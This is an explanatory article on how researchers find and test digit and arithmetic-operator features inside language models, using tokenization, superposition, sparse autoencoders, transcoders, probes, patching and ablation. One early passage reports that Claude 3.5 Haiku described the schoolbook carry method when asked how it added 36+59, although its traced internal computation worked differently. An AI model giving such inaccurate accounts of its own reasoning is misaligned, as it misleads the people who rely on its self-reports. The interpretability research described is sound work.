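# Digit and Arithmetic-Operator Features in Language Models

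## How a language model reads and answers a sum

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "36+59=", a good model predicts 95, although nobody wrote an addition routine into it. Training adjusted billions of numerical weights to improve the model's predictions, and whatever procedure produces the 95 is in those weights. Researchers looking for that procedure have found internal signals, usually called *features*, that stand for particular digits or for arithmetic operators such as plus and minus. For example, one might be a pattern of activity that appears when a number ends in 6. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow.

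Simply asking the model does not get very far. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave this sum to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It answered 95 and, when they asked how, produced the schoolbook account: 6+9=15, carry the 1, then 3+5+1=9. The activity they traced inside it looked quite different. One chain of features estimated the size of the answer, from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "a sum near 92". Another chain dealt only with last digits, from "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (They read all this off a simplified stand-in for the model, and they say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. So it is a good hypothesis about this sum, with some experiments behind it.)

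### How the text becomes tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into *tokens*, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and passes only their index numbers to the model. In Llama 3, the token for 9 has index 24 and the token for 10 has index 605 (Cacioli, 2026, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*). These indices don't show that ten comes after nine, so the model has to learn this from how the tokens occur in text.

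Older tokenizers applied byte pair encoding to digits as to any other characters, making tokens out of strings that appeared often. The resulting number tokens are haphazard, so 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) counts single tokens for 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999 in GPT-2, and for all 1,000 in Llama 3 8B. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) compared models from 2020 to 2024 and found that developers had moved away from the older scheme in two different ways.

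| How the tokenizer cuts numbers | Some models that do it | 36 | 8302080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 | 3 · 6 | 8 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 8 · 0 |
| Up to three digits per token, from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and 3.1 | 36 | 830 · 208 · 0 |
| Whatever byte pair encoding produced | GPT-3, Claude 2.1, the 2024 OLMo | varies | varies |

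Both regular schemes are still in use. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Qwen3 splits numbers mostly into single characters and Olmo3 mainly into groups of three digits. The evidence for recent Claude models is indirect. Desyatirikov inferred three-digit groups from the token counts that Anthropic's interface returned in September 2026 (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026).

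Grouping digits from the left can cut the answer at different powers of ten from the numbers being added. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the numbers become 830·208·0 and 352·945·6, and the answer becomes 118·315·36. When Singh and Strouse put commas into such problems to make the groups line up from the right, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so familiarity with commas was not the reason. Without separators, accuracy fell to 8.25% when the answer was longer than both of the numbers being added, and every wrong answer of the right length went wrong at the fourth digit, where the second token starts. These percentages describe models from 2023, not current ones, but such a regular error suggests that the model was running some definite procedure over tokens.

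Digit groups cannot be misaligned in two-digit numbers, but the tokenization scheme still determines what a digit feature could be. Llama 3 receives "36+59=" as four tokens (36, +, 59 and =), none of which is the digit 6. Any signal it has for "ends in 6" must therefore be learned as a property of tokens such as 16, 26 and 36. A model with one token per digit receives the 6 separately, but when it processes the 3, it does not yet have access to the following text that would show whether the 3 is a tens digit or a whole number. It must also compute the carry before it outputs the 9 of 95, because the 9 comes before the 5. A finding about digits in one of these families of models may therefore not hold in the other.

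### From the tokens to an answer

Llama 3 8B, the open model used in much of the research on this subject, is a *transformer*, a stack of layers that each have an attention part and a feed-forward part. It has 32 layers with 32 attention heads in each, according to a table reprinted in *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). The developers' report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists vectors of 4,096 numbers, 14,336 hidden units in each feed-forward block, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

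The model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, its *embedding*. This vector is the starting state of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It computes nothing itself; each layer takes a linear reading of it and adds a result back in. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

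r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽⁰⁾ is the embedding, and a⁽ⁱ⁾ and m⁽ⁱ⁾ are what the attention part and the feed-forward part of layer *i* contribute. Layers only ever add. A later layer can remove something from the stream only by adding its negative.

*Attention heads* move information between positions. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, reads from the stream at those positions, and adds the weighted sum of what it reads to the stream at the current position. The stream at "=" initially encodes only that the token is an equals sign. The model produces its answer there, so some heads have to bring in information about 36, + and 59 from earlier positions.

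The feed-forward part, or *MLP*, works on one position at a time. Its hidden units are the *neurons*. In Llama 3 they have a gated form that goes back to Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and that *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) also lists for DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. If x is the residual stream as the block receives it (after a rescaling step), the activation of neuron *j* is

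hⱼ = Swish(x·wⱼ) × (x·vⱼ)

Here wⱼ and vⱼ are two sets of learned weights, so the neuron takes two separate readings of the same stream. Swish(z) is z times the logistic function of z, so it is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative. The neuron then adds hⱼ times its own output vector to the stream. An older, ungated neuron takes a single reading, so it can only add up evidence about the two numbers and apply a threshold to the total. A gated neuron can multiply a reading that depends on 36 by a reading that depends on 59. This looks useful for arithmetic, but experiments are needed to show whether trained neurons separate the two numbers this cleanly.

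After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream at "=" with one vector for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The results are the output scores, or *logits*, and the token with the highest score is the most likely continuation. Because dot products are linear, contributions to a score add up (again leaving aside a rescaling). If one part of the model raises the scores of all numbers around 92 and another part raises the scores of all numbers that end in 5, then 95 gets both increases and can score highest even if no single component has computed the whole sum.

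### Features and superposition

A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity, or a small group of directions, that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text or of the computation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, put the idea in a formula:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature *i* is active on this input, and b is a constant. Only a few of the fᵢ should be nonzero on any input.

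A "recognisable property" is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include "cat plus car". The second, a concept that humans understand, is too narrow because a model may have found something that people have not. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues still called the notion fuzzy.

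There is no reason to expect an individual number in the residual stream, such as the 1,507th of the 4,096, to represent a feature. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and get exactly the same model. Neurons are better candidates because the nonlinear step treats each of them separately, but many still respond to unrelated kinds of text. Bricken and colleagues describe one, in a small one-layer model, that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

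The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a model can hold more features than it has dimensions as long as few of them are active at once. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

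The geometry of the pentagon explains both the benefit and the drawback of the scheme. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so when one feature is fully active, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, and a reading along either of the far ones gives about −0.81. A threshold can filter out both errors. But if two features with a third between them are both fully active, the third reads about 0.62 although it is off, and the two active ones read only about 0.19 each. The scheme therefore works only if such pairs are rarely active together.

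A space of thousands of dimensions has far more room, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) give a bound on how small the worst overlap can be when there are many more features than dimensions. The bound is about one over the square root of the dimension, or 1/64 for Llama 3 8B. They also found strong superposition in four families of open language models. By the middle of Llama 3 8B, some 229,000 neurons have written to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so the directions they write in cannot all be at right angles.

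Digit features stored this way should rarely interfere with each other, since most text contains few numbers. But in a sum, several digit features are active at once, along with whatever represents the operator, so interference is probably worst on the prompts researchers use to study these features.

Because of superposition, researchers train extra networks (sparse autoencoders and transcoders) to separate a model's activity into features. Individual neurons can still be useful, however. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's performance on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. The number was this small because they built the circuits from the neurons' activations. Circuits built from the block's output, where the neurons' contributions have already been mixed together, were about 100 times larger.

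### What "a feature for 7" could mean

A feature reported as representing the digit 7 could represent at least five different things. We can distinguish each possibility from an alternative by testing the feature on a pair of similar inputs.

| What the feature stands for | Active on | Silent on |
|---|---|---|
| the token 7 | the 7 in 7+15= | the 47 in 47+15=, where 47 is a single token |
| a 7 in the ones place | 47 | 74 |
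| a 7 in the tens place | 74 | 47 |
| an operand (one of the numbers to add) that ends in 7 | 47+12= | 45+12= |
| an answer that will end in 7 | 45+12= | 47+12= |

The difference between the last two is easy to miss. Both can be active at the "=" sign, but on these prompts each is active exactly where the other is inactive. The digits in the running example are also easy to confuse. In 36+59=95, the 5 is the tens digit of an operand and the ones digit of the answer, and the 9 is the reverse. A "5 feature" that is active at the end of this prompt might represent the 5 in 59 or the 5 in 95.

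Operator characters are also ambiguous. The character "+" occurs in C++ and in front of international phone numbers, and "-" can be a hyphen, a minus sign, or a separator in dates and year ranges. A text can also call for addition without containing a plus sign. The feature that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, so the original feature was doing addition there. Such citations are fairly common in the public datasets the researchers used, and someone who had seen only those examples might well have called it a feature for publication dates.

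Arithmetic is a good place to map features because one can catch labeling mistakes by counting. Every prompt has a known correct answer, and there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so one can run them all. Two careful people may disagree about which texts should activate a feature for irony, but the label "the sum ends in 5" picks out exactly 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts. The label "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" picks out 200, all of them among those 1,000. Because the prompt 36+59= fits both labels, it can't show which one is right. Testing the feature on the other 800 prompts can. For example, on 41+54=, which also makes 95, a feature for the answer's last digit should be active and a feature for the pair 6 and 9 should not.

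## Searching for digit features

Researchers look for digit features in sparse autoencoders, transcoders, and the model's own MLP neurons. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders require separate training, and the training objective affects which features a search can find.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes one vector of the model's activity, such as the residual stream at a single token, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an *encoder* computes how active each feature is:

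fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

A *decoder* then rebuilds the vector with the same sum that defined features earlier:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here eᵢ is the set of weights that detects feature *i*, and b and cᵢ are learned constants. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature's activation is either zero or positive. A negative cᵢ sets a threshold that filters out interference from overlapping directions.

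Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, puts a price on activity, and λ sets the price. Without the penalty, the network could spread every vector over thousands of features. Without the reconstruction error, it could switch everything off. (Each dᵢ also has to have length 1. Otherwise the network could halve all the activations, double all the directions, and pay half the penalty for the same result.)

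This loss has no term for digits or any other kind of meaning. Researchers hope that the features that minimize it will match the properties that the model itself represents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 neurons. Working out 131,072 activations from 512 numbers is possible only because nearly all of the activations are zero. The team also looked for a single, easily measured number that would show whether an autoencoder had worked, but did not find a satisfactory one.

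The L1 penalty has a side effect. Suppose only one feature is present, with strength *a*. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. So the penalty makes an active feature look weaker than it is, and erases it altogether if its strength is below λ/2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) removes the penalty and uses a different encoder:

f(x) = TopK(W(x − b))

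TopK keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. *Llama Scope* (2024), a public set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, uses this method. But TopK can set a feature to zero merely because *k* others were stronger, so a weak digit feature might drop out in the middle of a sum.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder can show that the residual stream contains "the sum ends in 5" after some MLP layer, but not how the layer produced it. To trace that, a researcher would have to go back through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a sparse substitute for the layer instead:

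zᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

TC(x) = b + z₁(x)d₁ + z₂(x)d₂ + …

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁(x) + z₂(x) + …)

A transcoder is almost the same network, but x is the MLP's input, and training compares the result with the MLP's output. Each feature therefore reads from the input through eᵢ and writes to the output through dᵢ. In principle, one feature could read "a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9" and write "ends in 5".

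This makes connections between layers easy to compute. The contribution of feature *i* to a feature *j* in a later layer, at the same token, is

zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ·eⱼ)

Only zᵢ(x) depends on the prompt, so a researcher can compute the dot product of the two features once and use it for every prompt. Paths through attention heads need a separate formula. Dot products also work with token embeddings. Dunefsky and colleagues took one feature from the first layer of GPT-2 small and computed the dot product of its reading side with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature presumably detects Eastern European surnames. For a digit feature in an early layer, one could check without running any prompts whether 7, 17 and 27 rank highest.

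Transcoder features seem nearly as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. The same researchers tried to interpret 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, both for Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, a difference too small to favour either method.

Many of a transcoder's features, including the important ones for arithmetic, are near-copies of single neurons (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026)), so it is less clear how often a transcoder finds anything that was not already visible in the model.

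### The model's own neurons

Arora and colleagues searched the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly, without the extra network. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each sum, they computed each neuron's *attribution score*, a linear estimate of how much the neuron contributed to the scores of the five most likely next tokens.

They then chose a label, such as "the answer ends in 7", and used the AUROC to measure how well each neuron's attribution score separated the sums that fit the label from the rest. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sum that fits the label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. A neuron unrelated to the label has an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. A value near 0 is as informative as a value near 1, since it means the neuron's score is reliably lower when the label fits.

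For the last digit of the sum, each of the ten digits had at least one neuron above 0.93, and the best neurons for 1, 2, 5 and 7 were above 0.99. One neuron in layer 23 accounted for an average of 1.64% of the top tokens' total score when the answer ended in 7, and 0.00% when it didn't.

The tens digit also had many high-scoring neurons, but their heat maps over the two operands were noisier. Some of them scored well for two different digits:

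| Neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tens digit of the sum (AUROC) | Another tens digit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| layer 22, no. 568 | 4 (0.965) | none |
| layer 21, no. 13150 | 6 (0.946) | none |
| layer 20, no. 11837 | 3 (0.932) | 4 (0.926) |
| layer 31, no. 7221 | 9 (0.917) | 8 (0.824) |
| layer 31, no. 1290 | 1 (0.891) | 0 (0.867) |
| layer 19, no. 5338 | 2 (0.862) | 7 (0.829) |

Arora and colleagues suspect that these neurons approximate the size of the whole sum rather than compute its tens digit. That idea fits the neurons that respond to 3 and 4, or to 8 and 9, well, but it doesn't fit the neuron for 2 and 7, because sums in the twenties and seventies are 50 apart. A signal that repeats every 50 numbers would fit that neuron better.

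A search over so many neurons and labels could produce high scores by luck. To check this, the team ran the same search for remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. Luck should also have produced some high scores for remainders modulo 3 or 7, but those AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Apart from 10, only 2 and 5, both of which divide 10, produced strong neurons of their own, one each.

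These scores measure how much a neuron contributes to the answer, not how active it is, so the method can overlook a neuron that is strongly active on every number ending in 7 but has little effect on the output.

### Last-digit features in Pythia-1.4B

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found digit features while studying attention heads that turn an item in an ordered list into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday or 1 into 2. These *successor heads* occur in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The strongest one in Pythia-1.4B, an open model, is in layer 12 and can produce the next item using only the first MLP layer's output for the token. The team therefore investigated what in that output lets the head follow 13 with 14.

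They trained a sparse autoencoder on those outputs, with 512 features and λ = 0.3. The tiny training set consisted of the number tokens from 0 to 500, with and without a leading space, plus number words, ordinals, months, days and similar lists. They held back a tenth of the tokens for validation. To choose the settings, they trained pairs of autoencoders and checked how closely the features of one matched those of the other, reasoning that a real feature should appear in both.

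For each number from 0 to 99, they then removed one feature at a time from the reconstruction and passed the result through the successor head. They defined a number's most important feature as the one whose removal most damaged the prediction of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share their most important feature. On average, 58.5% of the ten numbers ending in a given digit shared the most common one. The team averaged these most common features over 100 training runs to get ten directions, f₀ to f₉. When they passed f₃ alone through the head, the output favoured numbers ending in 4.

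An autoencoder trained on about a thousand tokens could easily find spurious structure, so Gould and colleagues looked for the same features in two other ways. A linear probe trained to read the last digit from the same outputs learned similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with f₀ through f₉. Among the 16 first-layer neurons that mattered most to the head, the most common pattern was a spike at every tenth number. The same bands of ten also appeared in Pythia-2.8B and a GPT-2 model with the same autoencoder settings.

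**Other ordered lists.** The team trained the probe only on numerals, then tested it on 102 other tokens, including number words, ordinals, Roman numerals, months and days. The right answer for both "February" and "twelve" is 2. The probe got 94 tokens right and missed January, December, Friday, Saturday, Sunday, V, X and XV. January's failure makes some sense because f₁ behaved like November, the eleventh month. In a separate experiment, the researchers learned a linear split of each token's vector into one part for its position in a list and another for which list it belongs to. In an informal test of this split on words from no list, the position part of "triangle" decoded to 3 and that of "week" to 7.

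**Interventions.** If f₅ and f₇ carry the digit, replacing one with the other should change the head's output. The researchers took the vector for "fifth", subtracted a multiple of f₅, added the same multiple of f₇, and passed the result through the successor head. The highest-scoring ordinal was "eighth", as predicted. The multiple was the amount of f₅ already in the vector (for months they had to double it). Replacing a digit with a higher one worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months.

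Changing a digit to a lower one mostly failed. The head is already biased toward higher numbers, and f₀ to f₉ do not explain that bias. Two thirds of the downward changes in the twenties gave a result that was ten too high. The features could not steer the head at all for days or letters. The experiments ran through this one head rather than the whole model, so they are good evidence about what the head reads but weaker evidence about what Pythia does with a number in general.

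The failure on days may be specific to Pythia, or to an autoencoder trained mostly on numerals. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that matter for addition. These include all 16 neurons it identifies in that layer for calculating with months and all 15 for calculating with weekdays. At least in that model, working out a weekday seems to rely on neurons that are also used to add numbers.

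### A search for sevens

Suppose a researcher wants to find a feature for "ends in 7" in Llama 3.1 8B, using one of the *Llama Scope* dictionaries. The dictionary has 32,768 features, too many for her to read about them all.

Llama 3 encodes 1,000 numbers as single tokens, and 100 of them end in 7. She first puts each of the 1,000 numbers into a variety of sentences and sums, runs the model, and records each feature's activation at the number token. She would record at the "=" sign instead if she were looking for features of the operands or the answer.

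Next she ranks the features by AUROC. The ranking needs some care, as one can see by working out the scores of a few idealised features that are either fully on or off:

| The feature is active on | AUROC for "ends in 7" | Share of its active numbers that end in 7 |
|---|---|---|
| all numbers ending in 7 | 1.00 | 100% |
| all numbers ending in 2 or 7 | 0.94 | 50% |
| all odd numbers | 0.78 | 20% |
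| half of the numbers ending in 7 | 0.75 | 100% |
| only the number 7 | 0.505 | 100% |

A feature for all odd numbers ranks above one that is active only on numbers ending in 7 but misses half of them, so the researcher should look at the last column too. The same problem arises when features are ranked by the answer's last digit. A feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" covers 200 of the 1,000 sums that end in 5, so its AUROC for "the sum ends in 5" is only 0.60. Such a ranking would miss lookup features like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

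She reads the passages of ordinary text that most strongly activate each feature at the top of the list. She also computes which output tokens each feature promotes, by taking the dot product of its direction dᵢ with each token's output vector. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature in many open dictionaries, displays these tokens next to a short label. One GPT-2 feature there has a label about numbers, "particularly emphasizing the digits" six and seven. The tokens it promotes most are "teenth" and "teen", followed closely by "fold" and " hundred". All four can continue the words "six" and "seven", but "teenth" and "teen" don't follow the digits 6 and 7, so this is probably not a digit feature.

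Promoted tokens can also separate features whose labels are nearly identical. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a feature labelled "the number seven" promotes "7", "seven", "Seventh" and the Dutch "zeven" (Neuronpedia), so it pushes the model to write a seven. A feature in layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B is labelled "references to the number seven", but it promotes "zip", " Deadly", "-league" and "th" (Neuronpedia). It seems to respond to a seven the model has just read, since these tokens would continue 7-Zip, the seven deadly sins, seven-league boots and 7th. Neuronpedia also lists a similar feature in layer 20, which promotes "-figure" as well, and a GPT-2 feature that promotes " Wonders" most strongly. Someone looking for what makes a model write the 7 in 47 would want a feature more like Gemma's.

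Sometimes the promoted tokens don't help confirm a feature's label. A feature in layer 21 of a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama 8B is labeled "arithmetic operations on single digit numbers", but Neuronpedia lists its top tokens as "arat" and "adays", with low scores of 0.07. The feature may act through later layers and have little direct effect on the output. A Pythia-70M feature labeled as relating to digits and their positions in large numbers strongly promotes " detach", " sail" and " tow" (Neuronpedia), which makes the label look doubtful.

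Finally, the researcher writes her own label. The labels on Neuronpedia are guesses generated by language models, mostly from a feature's top examples, and two models can label the same feature differently. For one GPT-2 feature, GPT-3.5 wrote "numbers ending in 9 or 10" and GPT-4o mini wrote "references to specific numerical values or scores" (Neuronpedia). For a Gemma 3 12B feature, one label on Neuronpedia is "clustering, outliers, or electron configuration" and the other describes numeric tokens in general. The researcher's label is also a guess until she tests it on new prompts.

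Machine-written labels are especially unreliable for arithmetic, because the top examples come from ordinary text, which contains few sums. Among the neurons that Arora and colleagues found, one that tracks a 6 in the tens place of the sum already had a machine-written description about Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president for most of the 1960s. The description of the layer-23 neuron with an AUROC of 0.997 for answers ending in 7 begins "mentions of numerical data, dollar signs", and searching the descriptions for "seven" would not have found it.

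## Testing whether a feature means what its label says

A label such as "the answer ends in 5" implies both when the feature is active and how the model uses it. Operand grids and probes can test only when the feature is active. Patching, ablation, steering and alignment search can also test how the model uses it, because they change the model's activations and measure how its answer changes.

### The operand grid

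An operand grid is a heat map with the first number of a sum along the bottom and the second up the side. Each of its 10,000 cells shows how active the feature is on one sum, usually at the "=" sign. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) drew such maps for individual neurons in four open models, with a separate map for each operator.

| Pattern in the grid | What the feature depends on | Example |
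|---|---|---|
| one vertical stripe | the first number | it is 36 |
| one horizontal stripe | the second number | it is 59 |
| a wide vertical band | the rough size of the first number | it is in the thirties |
| vertical stripes every 10 cells | the last digit of the first number | it ends in 6 |
| one diagonal falling to the right | the sum | it is 95 |
| one diagonal rising to the right | the difference | the second number is 23 larger |
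| a wide falling band | the rough size of the sum | it is near 92 |
| falling diagonals every 10 cells | the last digit of the sum | it ends in 5 |
| dots every 10 cells in both directions | the last digits of both numbers | 6 and 9 |

The last two patterns are easy to confuse in a small or blurry picture, because all the dots for 6 and 9 lie on the diagonals for sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues therefore also compared patterns by computer. They multiplied each cell's value by how strongly the neuron's output vector promotes the right answer to that sum, then listed the cells with the highest results. They assigned a rule to the neuron if the overlap between these cells and the ones the rule picks out was above 0.6. This threshold is fairly loose, so a neuron could meet it despite many exceptions to the rule.

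Larger numbers need a different kind of grid, since a grid of every pair of numbers below 1,000 would have a million cells. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses a ten-by-ten grid for each digit position, showing a neuron's average activation for each pair of digits in that position. Averaging makes the grid readable but could hide that a neuron responds to a pair of tens digits only when there is a carry from the ones.

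### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from a model's activity. A linear probe for the last digit computes ten weighted sums of the activity, one for each digit, and picks the digit with the largest sum. Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes with 1,000 possible answers at each layer and token position of Llama 3 8B. The probes could read the answer accurately only at the "=" sign, and only from layer 16 onwards.

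A circular probe suits quantities that wrap around, as last digits do when 9 is followed by 0. It consists of two regressions, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* trains to satisfy

w₁·h + b₁ ≈ sin(2πn/T)

w₂·h + b₂ ≈ cos(2πn/T)

Here h is the model's activity, n is the number to read, and T is the period. With T = 10, all numbers ending in 5 have the same target, sine 0 and cosine −1, the point at 180° on a circle. Numbers ending in 9 belong at 324°, next to those ending in 0. An ordinary regression on the digit would put 9 and 0 at opposite ends of a line.

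A probe can read information that the model never uses. Attention heads copy both numbers to the "=" sign, so many of their properties may be readable there, including some that no later layer uses.

A successful reading can also have a different explanation. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested whether Ouro, a language model that runs its activity through the same layers several times, holds the intermediate sum a+b while it solves a longer problem. The sum was easier to read than a−b in all 24 problem templates. However, every problem needed a+b, so a fixed preference for sums would explain this result. The next check compared 30 combinations of the digits, excluding the final answer. The sum a+b was the easiest to read in one study but came second in the other, narrowly behind a−c. Under a rule fixed before this check, that weakened the claim that Ouro holds a+b itself.

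### Patching

Patching replaces part of a model's activity on one prompt with its value from another, the *counterfactual* prompt. In an example from Nikankin and colleagues, the original prompt is 226−68=, with the answer r = 158, and the counterfactual is 21+17=, with the answer r′ = 38. They patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time and measured the effect as

E = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

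P is a token's probability before the patch, and P\* is its probability afterwards. The first fraction is the relative rise in the counterfactual answer's probability, and the second is the relative fall in the original answer's probability.

Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.80 to 0.40 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.02 to 0.06. The first fraction is 0.04/0.02 = 2, the second is 0.40/0.40 = 1, and E is their average, 1.5. The second fraction divides by the probability after the patch, so halving a probability gives 1 and cutting it to a tenth gives 9. Neither fraction has an upper limit. If the probability of 38 rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, the first fraction would be 99 even though the model would still hardly ever answer 38. A few such prompts can dominate an average, so checking how often the model's top answer changes is also useful.

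The choice of counterfactual affects what a patch can show. The two prompts above differ in both numbers, the operator and the answer, so a large effect shows that a component matters for arithmetic, which is what the team wanted to know at that stage, but not which property it carries. To test whether a component carries only the answer, one could patch it from 41+54= into 62+33=. Both sums are 95, so the patch should change nothing if the component carries only the answer, but may well disrupt the output if it carries the individual numbers.

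*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared patching with replacing a component's activity with its average. Circuits found by patching reproduced the model's behaviour better, but the team also scored the circuits by patching, which somewhat favoured that method. One argument for patching is that each inserted value is one the component takes on some prompt.

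### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a feature to see what the model can no longer do. For a feature with activation zᵢ and direction dᵢ, this means subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the residual stream. Almost any change to the stream has some effect, so the effect of ablation needs to be compared with the effects of other changes.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) chose features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B that promote a clear group of related tokens. They set each feature to zero on the prompt where it was most active and measured the change in the score of its top token. They did the same with a control feature from the same layer, which was active at the same position and had a direction of similar length but no clear group of tokens. Zeroing the chosen feature changed the score more than zeroing the control in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.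 The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the chosen features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls. Some difference is unsurprising, since the chosen feature promotes the token whose score they measured. Almost no features in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B promote a clear group of tokens, so this measurement would be of little use for testing an early digit feature. It would be more informative to measure the effect on later features or on the final answer.

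Another test is to compare the effect of ablation on prompts that fit the label and prompts that do not. Nikankin and colleagues grouped neurons by the rule they seemed to follow, such as "the first number is even". They set one group at a time to zero and tested the model on 200 prompts it had previously answered correctly, 100 that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy generally fell more on the prompts that fit, which supports the labels. But accuracy on those prompts fell by an average of only 29 percentage points, from 95%. Some neurons did not activate on every prompt that fit their rule, and other groups of neurons also promoted the right answer. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a feature is unused.

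Steering tests a label by adding a feature or changing its strength, then checking whether the answer changes as the label predicts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, swapping features changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A specific prediction like this is more convincing than a drop in accuracy, because many interventions make a model worse at arithmetic, but few shift its answer by exactly three. When *Arithmetic in the Wild* steered Llama 3.1 8B along the directions of its circular probes, it used ten times the strength it had measured in the model. An effect at that strength shows what a direction can do, but is weaker evidence of what it normally does.

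### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search starts from a quantity the model might keep track of, such as the last digit of the answer, and learns where in the activity to find it. It trains a matrix R whose k columns are directions in the residual stream, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If the activity is h_o on the original prompt and h_c on the counterfactual, the method swaps the contents of this subspace:

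h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Rᵀh is a list of k numbers that give the position of h along the k directions. The formula replaces the original prompt's k numbers with the counterfactual's and leaves the part of h at right angles to those directions unchanged. Training adjusts R, but not the language model, until the swap produces the answers that the hypothesis predicts. For sums in Llama 3.1 8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild* used up to 16 of 4,096 directions.

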